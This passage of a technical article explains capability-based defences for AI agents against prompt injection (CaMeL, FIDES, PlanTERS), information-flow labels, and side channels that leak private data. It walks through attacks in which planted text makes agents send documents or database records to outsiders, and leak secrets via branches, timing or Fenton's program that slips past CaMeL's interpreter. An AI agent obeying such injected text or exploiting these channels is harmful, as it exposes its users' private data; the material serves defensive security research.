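# Side channels and approval fatigue in capability-based security for AI agents

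## How capability-based agent security works

Capability-based agent security is designed to stop text written by strangers from making an AI agent send a user's private data to the wrong place. An AI agent is a large language model connected to tools, which are functions that search a mailbox, fetch a file, send a message or pay a bill. The model picks a tool and its arguments, ordinary software runs the call, and the result goes back to the model, which picks the next call. A capability-based design attaches a tag to every piece of data in this loop. The tag records where the data came from and who may read it, and the software around the model checks the tags before it runs a call. The best-known such system is CaMeL (short for "CApabilities for MachinE Learning"), which Google DeepMind published in 2025. Microsoft's FIDES came out the same year and works on similar principles.

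### Prompt injection

Both systems exist because of prompt injection, which is text in an email, web page or file that an AI agent follows as if its user had written it. The name comes from a blog post by the programmer Simon Willison, *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022), about a demonstration by Riley Goodside. Goodside asked the language model GPT-3 to translate a passage into French, but the passage was an instruction to ignore the request and print a taunt, and GPT-3 did so.

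Prompt injection works because a language model receives the user's request and a stranger's email as a single stream of text. Willison (2025) points out in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that nobody knows a reliable way to make a model follow instructions in one part of that stream and ignore them in another. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) distinguish direct injection, where the user supplies the rogue instruction, from indirect injection, where an adversary plants it in material the agent reads while working. Indirect injection matters here because the user is its victim. For example, a user might ask an agent to summarise recent emails about a project and send the summary to a manager, when one of those emails contains a line ordering the agent to forward the top message in the mailbox to an outside address.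 Security engineers call an agent that complies a confused deputy, because it uses its authority on behalf of an attacker who lacks that authority.

Many defences filter a model's input or train the model to ignore planted instructions. They lower the success rate of attacks without ruling any attack out. Willison argues that a 99% detection rate is a failing grade in security, because attackers will look for the remaining 1%. Capability-based designs assume that a model that reads hostile text will sometimes obey it, so they use the system around the model to limit what an attacker can achieve when that happens.

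### The planner and the quarantined model

Willison (2023) took the first step towards such a system in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, which proposed dividing the work between two models. The planner receives the user's request and chooses the steps. It can call tools but never sees untrusted text. The quarantined model reads the untrusted text and has no tools. A controller, which is ordinary software, sits between the two models.

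For example, when a user requests a summary of the latest email, the planner instructs the controller to fetch the email and store it under a name such as $VAR1. The planner then requests a summary of $VAR1. The controller passes the text to the quarantined model, stores the reply as $VAR2, and reports to the planner only that the summary exists. Finally, the planner instructs the controller to display $VAR2. The planner never receives the text of the email or the summary, so an instruction hidden in the email cannot reach the model that holds the tools. Willison allowed one exception. If the quarantined model sorts a text into one of a fixed set of categories, the controller can verify that the answer is one of them and pass it to the planner.

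This split secures control-flow integrity, which *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) defines as the planner alone fixing which calls run, in what order and under what conditions. The split does not secure the arguments of those calls or the values on which a condition depends. The CaMeL researchers found this flaw in the 2023 proposal.

### One request as a plan

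Their example is a request to send Bob the document he requested in our last meeting, where a file of meeting notes holds both Bob's address and the name of the document. CaMeL's planner writes its whole plan as a program, in a restricted version of the Python language, before the system reads any data. For this request the program would look roughly like this:

```
notes    = find_recent_meeting_notes()
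doc_name = quarantined_model("Which document did Bob ask for?", notes)
address  = quarantined_model("What is Bob's email address?", notes)
document = fetch_document(doc_name)
send_email(recipient=address, attachment=document)
```

Now suppose an attacker with access to the notes has added a sentence that leads the quarantined model to return a different address. The same five lines run in the same order, so control-flow integrity holds, but the document goes to the attacker.

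CaMeL runs the program in its own interpreter, which tags each value and tracks which values derive from which others. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff et al., 2026) describes two tags: Sources, for where a value came from, and Readers, for who may read it. An injection that reaches the quarantined model can then only change the content of a variable, and the variable's tags show where it came from.

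### Labels and how they combine

Such a tag is generally called a label. In *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026), a label specifies who may observe the data (confidentiality) and what sources influenced it (integrity). Information-flow control, a technique that dates from the 1970s, carries labels along as a program combines data, and refuses actions whose labels break a rule.

In the simplest scheme, each half of a label has two values, so data is either public or secret and either trusted or untrusted. The values are ordered from less to more restrictive. When the program derives a value *z* from *x* and *y*, *z* gets the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both of theirs. Computer scientists call this label the join and write it ℓ(*z*) = ℓ(*x*) ⊔ ℓ(*y*). This means *z* is secret if either *x* or *y* is secret, and untrusted if either is untrusted.

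A finer scheme replaces the labels "public" and "secret" with a set of permitted readers. The join of two such sets is their intersection. If {A, B, C} may read one document and {B, C, D} may read another, only {B, C} may read a text that draws on both. Sets of possible authors combine by union instead, since anyone who could have written either document could have influenced the result.

Label tracking is coarse for language models because nobody can say with certainty which parts of a prompt influenced a model's answer. The safe default is to give the answer the join of the labels on everything in the prompt.

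Apply this to Bob's document. Say that the user, Bob and Carol can open the meeting notes, and that the document's own sharing settings name the user, Bob and Dana. The interpreter would then hold these labels when it reaches the last line of the plan:

| Value | Sources | Readers |
|---|---|---|
| `notes` | the shared notes file | user, Bob, Carol |
| `doc_name` | the notes file, through the quarantined model | user, Bob, Carol |
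| `address` | the notes file, through the quarantined model | user, Bob, Carol |
| `document` | the user's drive and, through `doc_name`, the notes file | user, Bob |

Carol drops out of the last row because she had no access to the document. Dana is allowed to read the document, but she drops out because the notes determined which document the agent fetched, and she isn't allowed to read the notes.

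### The policy check

Before each tool call the interpreter runs a policy check, a test of whether the labels on the call's data permit it. In CaMeL a policy is a small Python function that receives the call, its arguments and their tags, and returns allow or deny with a reason. Two policies do most of the work in this literature. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, the paper that introduced FIDES, set them out, and Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, gave them short names:

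- **Trusted action** permits a call only if the decision to make it, and each argument that the policy singles out, rests on trusted data alone.
- **Permitted flow** permits a call that sends data out only if every recipient already belongs to the data's reader set. With recipients *R* and readers *S*, the condition is *R* ⊆ *S*.

Permitted flow alone does not prevent prompt injection. A planted instruction may still trigger a call or change its content, but the data can only reach people already entitled to it. Trusted action is stricter and blocks far more legitimate work, because so much of what an agent handles comes from outside. Kolluri and colleagues therefore require trusted action for consequential calls in general, but accept either policy for tools that send data.

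When the last line of Bob's plan runs and `address` holds Bob's real address, the call satisfies permitted flow and the email goes out, even though the address came from an untrusted file. If the notes contained an injection and `address` holds an outsider's address, the interpreter refuses the call. Permitted flow fails because the outsider is not among the readers, and trusted action fails because the recipient derives from the notes.

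In the third case, the notes are clean, but Bob does not yet have access to the document, which may be why he asked for it. As in the attack, the recipient is outside the reader set and the address comes from the notes, so the two cases have identical labels. A system that always refuses would fail the user here, so systems usually show an approval prompt, which asks the user to allow or deny this one email.

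The protection depends on what the policy requires. *Language-Based Agent Control* observes that without policies, CaMeL keeps its two models but checks no data flow, so the swapped address goes through. The same can happen with a policy in place. Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark of everyday agent tasks run with and without prompt injection. They used a looser version of trusted action that checks the decision to call a tool but ignores the labels of the arguments. Their rule for sending email accepts this version whenever permitted flow fails. As written, the rule would let Bob's document go to the outsider, because the decision to send an email came from the user and only the address was corrupt. Their general statement of the policy does cover arguments. Even with the looser rules, FIDES stopped every genuine attack in the test, while 152 attacks succeeded against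 an undefended agent. But those attacks planted instructions to make tool calls the attacker chose, so the result is little evidence of how FIDES would handle a corrupted argument in a call the user wanted.

### Relabelling on purpose

Labels only become more restrictive as data combines, so a working system needs a way to relax them. Declassification means deliberately relabelling secret data as releasable. For example, a user who approves the email to Bob declassifies the document for him alone. Endorsement means deliberately relabelling untrusted data as trusted, as when a user looks over the meeting notes and vouches for them.

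Some declassification happens without an approval prompt. If the user had typed Bob's address into the original request, both the decision and the recipient would be trusted, and the email would pass under trusted action even though Bob was not yet a reader. Researchers call this robust declassification, where a release counts as intentional because nothing untrusted influenced it.

FIDES also supports a form of endorsement based on the size of a value. The planner can force the quarantined model to answer yes or no, and the label then records that the value is a Boolean. A policy may accept this answer where it would reject free text, because one bit is too little to hold an instruction. Costa and colleagues did not enable this feature in their evaluation, since most AgentDojo tasks do not need it. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, worry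 about such relaxations because an auditor looking at a given run cannot tell an intended downgrade from a leak. In their programming language for agents, endorsement is an explicit instruction that a reviewer can find in the code, and they prove that relaxing integrity this way preserves the confidentiality guarantee.

### An older meaning of "capability"

In operating systems, the word "capability" has a different meaning. Dennis and Van Horn introduced it in 1966, and the Software Engineering Institute (SEI) at Carnegie Mellon University defines a capability as "a communicable, unforgeable token of authority". In *Capability Myths Demolished* (2003), Miller, Yee and Shapiro stress that such a token both designates a resource and confers the right to use it. A program can open any file it holds a reference to, and no others.

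In CaMeL, the tag on a variable such as `address` is a record that the interpreter checks when the plan above calls a tool, to determine where the data may go. Holding `address` gives the plan no additional power, unlike holding a classical capability, which controls what a program can reach.

Classical capabilities are also useful in agents. In *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026) have the agent write its actions as code in Scala, a language whose compiler can track which capabilities each piece of code uses. Secret data comes in a wrapper that accepts only functions that hold no capabilities. These functions can compute with the secret but can't write it to a file or send it over the network. The compiler rejects any other function before the code runs. From here on, "capability" means the data tag.

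### A fixed plan or a tainted context

CaMeL and FIDES differ in when the planner decides which steps to take. CaMeL plans once. Untrusted data may determine which of the plan's branches runs, but it cannot add a branch. This works well for Bob's request but not for a request to complete whatever tasks are due today in a to-do app, because the steps are in the data and the planner has to write the program without seeing them.

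FIDES calls its planner again after every step. When a tool returns a result, FIDES compares the label of each part with the label of the planner's context, which is everything the planner has read so far. Parts that would make the context more restrictive go into variables, as in Willison's scheme, and the planner sees the rest directly. The planner can pass a variable to another tool unread or ask the quarantined model about it. It can also inspect the variable, which CaMeL does not allow. If it inspects the to-do list, its context carries the list's label from then on. If the list is untrusted, every later decision is untrusted too, and each call that requires trusted action fails its check.

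Hiding data in variables can help an agent complete more tasks when a system enforces policies. Costa and colleagues tested this on AgentDojo's Slack tasks with OpenAI's GPT-4o. A basic agent completed 93.3% of the tasks without policies but only 20.0% with them, because nearly everything it read tainted its context. FIDES, which hides data in variables, completed 47.6% with policies. On travel tasks, the basic agent did better under policies, completing 73.0% to FIDES's 41.0%. Many travel tools may run in an untrusted context as long as nothing confidential leaks, so hiding data helped little, and GPT-4o often mishandled the variables. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, the gap on travel tasks narrowed, with the basic agent completing 75.0% and FIDES 68.0%.

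*Prompt Injection 2.0* (2025) cites CaMeL as solving 77% of AgentDojo tasks with security guarantees, against 84% for an undefended system. The drop is much larger for some kinds of task. Garby and colleagues found that turning on CaMeL's policy checks halved the share of banking tasks it completed.

### What the design promises

In return, the user gets a guarantee that does not depend on any model's ability to resist malicious instructions. Untrusted text cannot add steps to a CaMeL plan, and no tool call runs in either system unless its labels satisfy the policy or a person overrides the policy. The guarantee holds only if the user, the planner and the tools' own code are trustworthy and the labels are correct. Costa and colleagues, for instance, infer an email's readers from its sender and recipients, but someone may have shared it more widely since.

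The separation of planner and data also covers only one agent at a time. Peters-Gill and colleagues chained three CaMeL agents together, one to query a database, one to coordinate and one to send messages, and planted an injection in the database. The first two agents handled the text as untrusted data. The coordinator then included a summary of it in its request to the third agent, whose planner treated the request as its user's instructions and emailed the records to an outsider, though every agent had followed its rules. The researchers ran the agents without data-flow policies, so the experiment tested only the separation of planner and data. It showed that this separation fails when one agent's data becomes another agent's instructions. Their fix sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels.

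The designers deliberately leave some harms out of scope. An instruction in an email can make the quarantined model return an empty summary, or a summary that praises a particular hotel. No policy blocks this, because no data goes where it shouldn't and the sequence of tool calls stays the same. Costa and colleagues could block such text by requiring trusted sources for everything, but that would make the agent much less useful. They prefer to keep the text labelled as untrusted, and an interface can show that label to the user. These designs also don't guarantee that the agent will finish its work. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 41 defences, found that all of them protect integrity and 17 protect confidentiality, but none protects availability, for example by stopping an injection from trapping an agent in an endless loop.

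FIDES's confidentiality guarantee covers only explicit flows, in which a program copies one variable into another or computes one from another. Costa and colleagues considered a stronger property, noninterference, under which changing the secrets changes nothing an observer sees, but judged it too restrictive for a usable agent.

Private data can therefore still reach an outsider through things the labels do not cover, such as which branch of a plan runs or which web page the agent requests. When the labels are not enough to determine whether a data flow is legitimate, the system asks the user for approval, and users read these prompts less carefully as they receive more of them.

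## What a side channel is and how leakage is measured

### The confinement problem

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) considers a customer who gives private data to a program, called the service, that someone else owns. The service may pass the data to its owner, and the customer will generally see no sign of this, whereas bad work would show in the output. The confinement problem is the problem of running a program so that it cannot leak data in this way.

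Some of the leaks on Lampson's list are obvious, such as a message to the owner or a file left in the owner's directory. The bill is a less obvious leak, because the owner has to receive it and the service can encode data in the amount. A rigid format for bills reduces this leak to "a few bits or tens of bits". The service can also vary how heavily it uses the disk, and another program on the same machine can pick up the signal by observing how fast the machine runs. Even with noise, a suitable code will get the data through as long as the effect is not exactly zero, though perhaps very slowly.

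Forbidding the service to call any other program would be enough, but Lampson thought this quite impractical. His alternative was to let the customer determine everything the service puts into such channels. For instance, the customer could calculate the bill from published prices, and the operating system could hold the service to an agreed pattern of disk use, slowing it down if necessary. Where this would be too inefficient, the customer can accept some leakage and cap its rate. Lampson also doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in even a moderately complex system. This is a problem for AI agents, which routinely fetch pages and send messages where other people can see them.

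### Four definitions and a bank balance

Suppose an assistant can look up its user's bank balance and can send messages to a travel agent, who has no right to know the balance. Here are two things its plan might do:

```
balance = get_balance()        # only the user may read this

# explicit flow
send_message(travel_agent, "I have " + str(balance))

# implicit flow
if balance > 10000:
    send_message(travel_agent, "See you on Saturday")
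```

An **explicit flow** occurs when a plan copies one variable into another or computes one from another, as in the first message. The message inherits the balance's label, so the policy check blocks it, even if the plan rounds the balance first.

An **implicit flow** conveys information through which instructions run, without copying any data. Suppose a program sends a travel agent the message "See you on Saturday" only if a bank balance is above 10,000. The phrase is harmless and its label is public, because the planner wrote it before anyone looked up the balance. However, a travel agent who knows the rule can tell whether the balance is above 10,000 by whether the message arrives. Garby and colleagues use nearly the same example, with an attacker's address and the text "rich!".

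A **side channel** is anything an outsider can observe that depends on private data and that the labels do not cover. If labels follow only copied and computed data, the implicit flow above is a side channel. A stricter system can put the balance's label on everything inside the branch, so that the check blocks the message. Even then, a branch that does not run can leak, as in an example that goes back to Fenton. Other side channels involve no decision about whether to send. For example, the assistant might send "See you on Saturday" whatever the balance, but first write the user a note about her finances, which takes longer when she has more money. The message then arrives later when her balance is higher, and its label covers only the text, not the arrival time.

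A **covert channel** is a side channel that something inside the system deliberately uses to send information. For example, the assistant might confirm the trip only if the user can afford it. If the user asked for that rule, the leak is an accidental side effect of a sensible plan, but if a planted instruction imposed it, the message is a signal. The travel agent sees the same thing in both cases, but an attacker who chose the rule knows what a missing confirmation means and can choose a rule that reveals useful information.

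Lampson used "covert" a little differently, for channels that nobody intended for communication, such as the load on the machine. He classed the bill as a legitimate channel that the service abuses. *Multics Technical Bulletin 696*, an engineering note on the Multics operating system, is closer to the concerns of this literature. It describes covert channels as relying on information that processes can write and read but that is not "labeled" for access. For example, one process fills a shared table, and another process, which should learn nothing from the first, tests whether the table is full.

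In all these cases, private data influences something an outsider sees. Foerster and colleagues identified a related problem called branch steering, in which untrusted content, such as a fake button on a web page, makes a fixed plan take a valid but unwanted branch. This corrupts the agent's actions but doesn't necessarily leak data.

### Noninterference

Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, proposed a single test that catches every kind of leak without a list of mechanisms. Under this test, one group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does with a given set of commands affects what the second group sees.

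They made this exact by modelling a computer as a machine that moves from state to state as users issue commands, with a function that gives each user's output in each state. Take any sequence of commands *w*, delete all the commands that came from group *G*, and run the shortened sequence from the same starting state. Group *G* does not interfere with user *u* if *u* gets the same output both times:

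output to *u* after *w* = output to *u* after purge(*w*)

where purge(*w*) is the shortened sequence. The name "purge" comes from Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, who also explains the appeal of the definition. Earlier definitions of security described a mechanism, such as a table of permissions, and offered no guidance where the mechanism proved inadequate. Noninterference describes only the result.

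For private data, the usual test compares two runs that differ only in the secrets. For example, the assistant runs once with a balance of 4,000 and once with 14,000, with everything else the same. If the travel agent can tell the runs apart, the assistant fails the test, whether the balance was in the text or only determined which branch the assistant took, and whether or not anyone meant to send a signal.

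But this test depends entirely on what the output function includes. Goguen and Meseguer assumed that it includes all the information the system gives its users, though they noted that users can presumably learn things in other ways, which they did not try to describe. Suppose the output function records a message's text but not its arrival time. An assistant that always sends "See you on Saturday", but sends it later when the user's balance is higher, satisfies noninterference even though a travel agent who times the message can learn something about the balance.

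### Who is watching

So a claim that a system has no leaks is incomplete until somebody specifies the observer. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, does this for AI agents in a framework called PlanTERS. PlanTERS is a mathematical model of agents that, like CaMeL, fix their plan before they read anything untrusted. A runtime monitor, which plays the part of the policy check, allows or denies each tool call. A leak consists of two runs with different secrets and the same input from the attacker, in which the attacker observes different things. Dongol defines three levels of observation:

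- **Event level:** the attacker sees the contents and order of the calls that reach it.
- **Step level:** the attacker also sees at which step of the run each call happens.
- **Attacker with views:** the attacker also sees requests that the monitor refuses, for example through an error message or a public log, and may see which sources the agent reads.

Applied to variants of the bank assistant, the definitions give different verdicts on the same program:

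| What depends on the balance | Event level | Step level | With refusals visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| The text, "yes" or "no", of a message sent either way | leak | leak | leak |
| Whether a fixed message goes out one step earlier or later | no leak | leak | leak |
| Which of two forbidden addresses a refused request names | no leak | no leak | leak |
| Whether the travel agent gets a message or nothing | no leak reported | leak, if both runs take equally many steps | leak, if both runs take equally many steps |

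The last row is the original bank example, which both definitions can miss even though any real travel agent can distinguish a message from silence. The event-level definition misses the difference because it compares only runs in which the same number of calls reach the attacker between one read and the next. The step-level definition detects it only when the two runs are equally long, so it misses a plan that skips the sending step when the balance is low, which makes the run shorter. Dongol acknowledges the gap and notes that channels through the number of messages need a model that compares the relevant runs.

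A proof at the step level also does not automatically cover the event level, even though the step-level attacker sees more in any single run. Suppose the secret decides whether the agent takes one extra internal step, and an injection sends one bit of that secret. The event-level attacker detects this leak, but the step-level definition misses it because runs with different secrets now have different lengths. Dongol gives a condition under which the two levels agree, roughly that the pattern of reads and visible calls depends only on what the attacker sends.

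### Counting the leak in bits

Once the observer is fixed, the number of outcomes they can tell apart sets an upper limit on how much information a channel can carry. An observation with *k* distinguishable outcomes carries at most log₂ *k* bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes/no question whose answers are equally likely. If the attacker can watch *n* times, there are *kⁿ* possible sequences of outcomes, so the limit becomes *n* × log₂ *k* bits.

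For a sense of scale, here is the smallest number of uses that could single out a four-digit PIN, which has 10,000 possible values:

| Observation | Outcomes (*k*) | Bits per use | Uses needed for a PIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the agent makes one request | 2 | 1 | 14 |
| Which of 16 links the agent opens | 16 | 4 | 4 |
| How many requests it makes, from 0 to 255 | 256 | 8 | 2 |

The limit depends on what counts as an outcome. If the agent may also open none of the 16 links, there are 17 outcomes and the limit is about 4.1 bits. If the observer can also tell in which second of a minute the agent opened one of the 16 links, there are 960 outcomes and the limit is about 9.9 bits. The number of runs matters just as much. Even at one bit per run, an agent that automatically retries failed plans may leak many bits, because the attacker may get many runs.

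A leak of only a few bits can still reveal an entire secret. If the secret has only two possible values, such as whether someone has a particular illness, one yes/no observation can be enough. The message about Saturday reveals little about the exact balance, but it does reveal whether the user has more than 10,000.

### Average leakage and the chance of a correct guess

log₂ *k* is a ceiling, and most channels carry less on average. If only one user in ten has a balance above 10,000, the message-or-silence channel carries about 0.47 bits per use rather than 1, because silence is what the travel agent expected anyway. This average is the standard measure from Claude Shannon's information theory. It is zero for a deterministic program exactly when the program satisfies noninterference, which is reassuring. Whether the non-zero values mean much for security is less clear.

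Geoffrey Smith argued in 2009 that they can be badly misleading. His examples appear in Aarhus University's *Quantitative security* (2025), a set of course slides, and one of them again in *Source-level reasoning* (2024). Put in terms of two assistants, each holds a secret code between 0 and 65,535, with every value equally likely:

- Assistant A discloses the whole code if it is divisible by 8, and otherwise gives a fixed reply.
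- Assistant B always discloses the last three binary digits of the code and nothing else.

A leaks about 2.2 bits on average and B leaks 3, so B is worse by this measure. But an attacker who watches A learns the whole code one time in eight, while an attacker who watches B still has 8,192 candidates left and only one chance in 8,192 of guessing correctly. A's average is low because its occasional full leaks are averaged with many runs that leak almost nothing.

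Smith's alternative measures how much an observation improves the chance that the attacker's best single guess is right. Without any observation, the chance of guessing either code is 1 in 65,536. Watching B multiplies this chance by 8, and watching A multiplies it by 8,193. Smith defines leakage as the base-2 logarithm of this factor, which gives 3 bits for B and about 13 for A.

The number of possible outputs, *k*, limits both measures of leakage. Seeing the output leaks at most log₂ *k* bits on average and multiplies the expected chance of a correct first guess by at most *k*. That factor is exactly *k* when the program involves no randomness and all secrets are equally likely. For a random four-digit PIN, one choice among 16 links raises the chance of a correct first guess from 1 in 10,000 to at most 16 in 10,000.

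Anyone who quotes a leak in bits should also say how many guesses the attacker gets, because two leaks of nearly the same size can differ in how much they help an attacker with several guesses. An assistant that always discloses everything except the last three binary digits of a code leaks 13 bits by Smith's measure, almost exactly the same as A, but it never discloses a whole code. An attacker with one guess does about equally well against both assistants, but one with eight guesses gets every code from the new assistant and still only about one in eight from A.

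### Disclosure that the user wants

Noninterference requires zero leakage, which a useful agent often cannot achieve. In Dongol's example, Alice authorises a calendar assistant to reply to anyone's emailed meeting request with the times she is free. An outsider who sends a request learns about her calendar, as Alice intends, but the assistant violates noninterference because its reply depends on private data.

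Declassification can permit the reply, but someone has to write a release policy for each task. Dongol adds that such a policy describes what the agent may release, but not what a prompt injection adds.

Whether an agent's model obeys planted instructions is also a poor test of whether the agent is insecure, or at least of whether it leaks. Suppose the outsider's email orders the assistant to send the calendar, instead of requesting a meeting, and the assistant obeys. It has done something Alice did not authorise, but the outsider could have learned the same thing by asking for a meeting.

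Relative security, the property that PlanTERS checks, is defined by this comparison. The reference agent runs the same plan under the same monitor, but its model never obeys untrusted content. The real agent is relatively secure if, for any two secrets an attacker can tell apart by watching it, some input would let the attacker tell them apart by watching the reference agent. The plan serves as the release policy. The idea comes from research on speculative execution, in which a processor runs instructions early based on a guess. The reference there is the same program run strictly in order.

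The order to send the calendar passes this test, because a genuine meeting request would reveal the same calendar. But if the assistant also has access to a private password-reset code, and the email adds "also include the reset code", obeying would violate relative security, because no email could make the reference agent send that code.

Under this definition, a monitor that denies every call makes any agent relatively secure, so somebody has to check separately that the agent still does its job. Tightening a monitor can also make a relatively secure agent insecure. Suppose a plan emails a secret to the attacker by design, and an injection puts the same secret in a web request. The agent is relatively secure because the plan reveals the secret anyway. If the monitor then forbids the email but not the web request, the reference agent reveals nothing, and the injected request counts as a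 leak.

More seriously, relative security does not limit how much an injection reveals in one run. Suppose a plan lets an outsider guess a PIN and answers only "right" or "wrong", but an injection makes the real agent send the whole PIN. Dongol shows that this agent still satisfies relative security. The outsider could already tell any two PINs apart by guessing one of them, so the injection creates no new distinction, even though it reveals about 13 bits and the plan reveals at most one. The agent fails a stricter version, uniform relative security, which requires the reference agent's input to depend only on what the attacker sent and not on which secrets are being compared. The outsider's guess can then no longer be chosen to fit the two PINs under comparison.

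### What PlanTERS proves

Dongol gives verdicts on 25 small example agents and proves each verdict in Isabelle/HOL, a system in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Ten agents are secure, nine leak, and six are secure only under a stated condition. In four of those six, the condition concerns what the attacker can see. For example, an injection might call an internal tool that works only if the user has switched on a private setting. This reveals the setting to an attacker who can see the error message, but not to one who can't see refusals. Similarly, one of the approval designs is secure only if the attacker can't see timing.

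In the example closest to the bank balance, a plan branches on the quarantined model's answer and sends the attacker either 1 or 0. Both values are public constants, so the message passes every check in a system that tags data as CaMeL's normal mode does. But an injection can make the answer depend on the user's private notes, and the choice of branch then leaks one bit about them. Because a message goes out in both cases, even the event-level attacker detects the leak.

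More generally, every plan is relatively secure at the event level if the agent's first read of untrusted content makes the monitor permanently withdraw every tool that an injection could call. The proof assumes that an injection triggers only one tool call, and that nothing the model reads during the run affects when it follows the injection. It therefore does not cover a model whose response to the injection depends on a secret it has read. Withdrawing tools also makes the agent less useful, since an agent that loses its email tool after reading an email cannot reply.

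The individual verdicts are narrower. Most of the plain "secure" verdicts cover only the attack in the example, and Dongol describes the examples as litmus tests rather than complete applications. The verdict on the calendar assistant, for example, covers the order to send the calendar but not every email somebody might write.

Dongol also places side channels outside the scope of the work, although the framework's stronger observers see timing and refusals. PlanTERS measures time in steps of a simplified program, and it does not represent how many milliseconds a model takes to answer, how large an encrypted packet is, or what other programs on the same machine can detect. It also excludes tools whose reply depends on the request, such as a search engine that the attacker runs. The proofs assume that showing the user a reply has no effect the attacker can see, which is false for any interface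 that loads an image from the attacker's server.

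## Leaks through branches, loops, errors and retries

Some side channels arise inside the agent's own program. Designers have the best chance of closing these, because the interpreter runs every instruction of a plan and can label the result.

### Labelling the control context

The standard remedy is strict tracking, which gives everything done inside a branch or loop the label of the condition that controls it. The technique goes back to work by Dorothy and Peter Denning in the 1970s. The interpreter keeps one extra label, called the program-counter label or *pc*, for the data that determined which instruction is running. When a plan reaches a condition *c*, the steps inside run under *pc* ⊔ ℓ(*c*), and the old *pc* comes back when the branch ends. Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, a system for agents that keep data from one request to the next, write the label of a step that uses variables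 *x*₁ to *xₙ* as

ℓ(step) = *pc* ⊔ ℓ(*x*₁) ⊔ … ⊔ ℓ(*xₙ*)

The policy check then tests this label, where a weaker system would test only the labels of the arguments.

If a branch makes the assistant send the travel agent "See you on Saturday" only when its user's bank balance is above 10,000, the message takes on the balance's label and the check blocks it. Garby and colleagues report that CaMeL blocks an email in a nearly identical plan for this reason, though CaMeL's normal mode, which Dongol models, labels only data and would let the email out. The trust half of the label works the same way, so if the condition depends on a stranger's email, every step in the branch counts as untrusted.

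A loop can leak the length of a private list. Suppose the assistant fetches a public exchange-rate page once for each payment in the list. The requests are identical and contain nothing private, but the website's operator can count them. Strict tracking gives the body of the loop the same label as the list, so the check blocks even the first request.

A plan that catches an error and continues has taken a branch, because the error-handling code runs only because of the data that caused the error. Garby and colleagues' programming language for agents, LLMbda, makes this explicit. If the interpreter cannot parse a model's reply, the program receives an ordinary labelled value containing "false" and an error message, and any code that tests this value runs under the value's label.

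An error that halts the whole run is harder to track. Suppose the assistant divides a number by the balance and then, whatever the result, sends "See you on Saturday". If the balance is zero, the division fails and the run stops before the message is sent. The message is outside any branch, so its label is public, and a travel agent who was expecting it can infer from its absence that the balance is zero. This leaks at most one bit per run, but strict tracking misses it because there is no instruction to attach the balance's label to.

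Treating everything after a risky step as secret is impractical because almost any step can fail. *Termination-Insensitive Noninterference Leaks More Than Just a Bit* (Askarov, Hunt and colleagues, 2008) describes the alternatives as a difficult proof that the program never gets stuck or a "draconian" ban on constructs such as loops with secret conditions. Most systems therefore accept the leak and guarantee termination-insensitive noninterference, under which private data may influence whether a run finishes but not what it produces if it does. A refusal by the security check also halts the run, and *Generalizing Permissive-Upgrade in Dynamic Information Flow Analysis* (2015) counts it as part of the one bit of leakage that this guarantee tolerates.

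### Label creep

Strict tracking also blocks a lot of legitimate work. The security proof in *From Fine- to Coarse-Grained Dynamic Information Flow Control and Back* (2022), a tutorial on these methods, relies on two restrictions: code that runs under a secret condition can change only secret memory and produce only secret results. Suppose a user asks an assistant to book a train if she can afford it. The booking depends on her balance, which the railway is not entitled to read, so the check blocks it even though she asked for it.

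A variable set in the branch keeps its secret label after the branch ends, and later steps that use the variable become secret too. Restrictive labels can spread this way until the system refuses ordinary actions, a problem called label creep.

Conversations with a model are especially prone to it, because a single private message makes all later replies private. In LLMbda, a programmer can limit this with the `fork` instruction, which runs a side conversation and then restores the earlier history, so that only the returned answer carries the new label. Another approach is to estimate which parts of the context influenced an output and ignore the labels on the rest. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) credits this idea to Siddiqui and colleagues, but points out that their system only computes labels and does not enforce privacy checks.

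### An assignment that never runs

Strict tracking has a gap even in programs that finish normally. The example comes from Fenton in 1974, and Garby and colleagues found that it gets past CaMeL's interpreter. Here it is with the bank balance as the secret:

```
tmp  = True
rich = True
if balance > 10000:
    tmp = False
if tmp:
    rich = False
if rich:
    send_message(travel_agent, "See you on Saturday")
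```

The interpreter raises a variable's label when it assigns to the variable under a secret condition. These are the values and labels after each step:

| Step | Balance above 10,000 | Balance of 10,000 or less |
|---|---|---|
| First two lines | `tmp` True, public; `rich` True, public | `tmp` True, public; `rich` True, public |
| `if balance > 10000` | Assignment runs: `tmp` False, **secret** | Assignment skipped: `tmp` True, public |
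| `if tmp` | Assignment skipped: `rich` True, public | Assignment runs: `rich` False, public |
| `if rich` | Condition public, message goes out | Condition public, no message |

With a high balance, `rich` stays True only because `tmp` became False, so its value depends on the balance. But the assignment that would have raised the label on `rich` never ran. With a low balance, `tmp` stays True because of the balance, and the assignment that would have raised its label didn't run either. The check blocks nothing in either case, and the travel agent gets the message exactly when the balance is above 10,000.

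One repair is Austin and Flanagan's no-high-upgrade rule, which LLMbda uses. Under this rule, the interpreter halts any run that would change a public variable under a secret condition. The program above now stops at `tmp = False` when the balance is high and runs to the end without sending anything when it is low, so the travel agent gets no message either way. However, if the program ended with some other public message, that message would arrive only when the balance was low, so the halt still reveals up to one bit.

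In an agent, the public variable may be the conversation itself. In an example from Garby and colleagues, a program tells a model to remember that *x* is false. If a secret is true, the program then tells the model to set *x* to true. Finally, it asks for *x*. If the secret is false, the program never sends the second message, so the conversation would stay public and the answer would reveal the secret. LLMbda prevents this by halting the run when the program tries to send the second message.

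The other fix is to examine both branches before running either, as SPA does. Its small language for plans also rules out Fenton's program, because a plan cannot assign to the same variable twice and a variable created inside a branch disappears when the branch ends. This also means that a plan cannot pick a value in a branch and use it afterwards.

### From one bit to a whole secret

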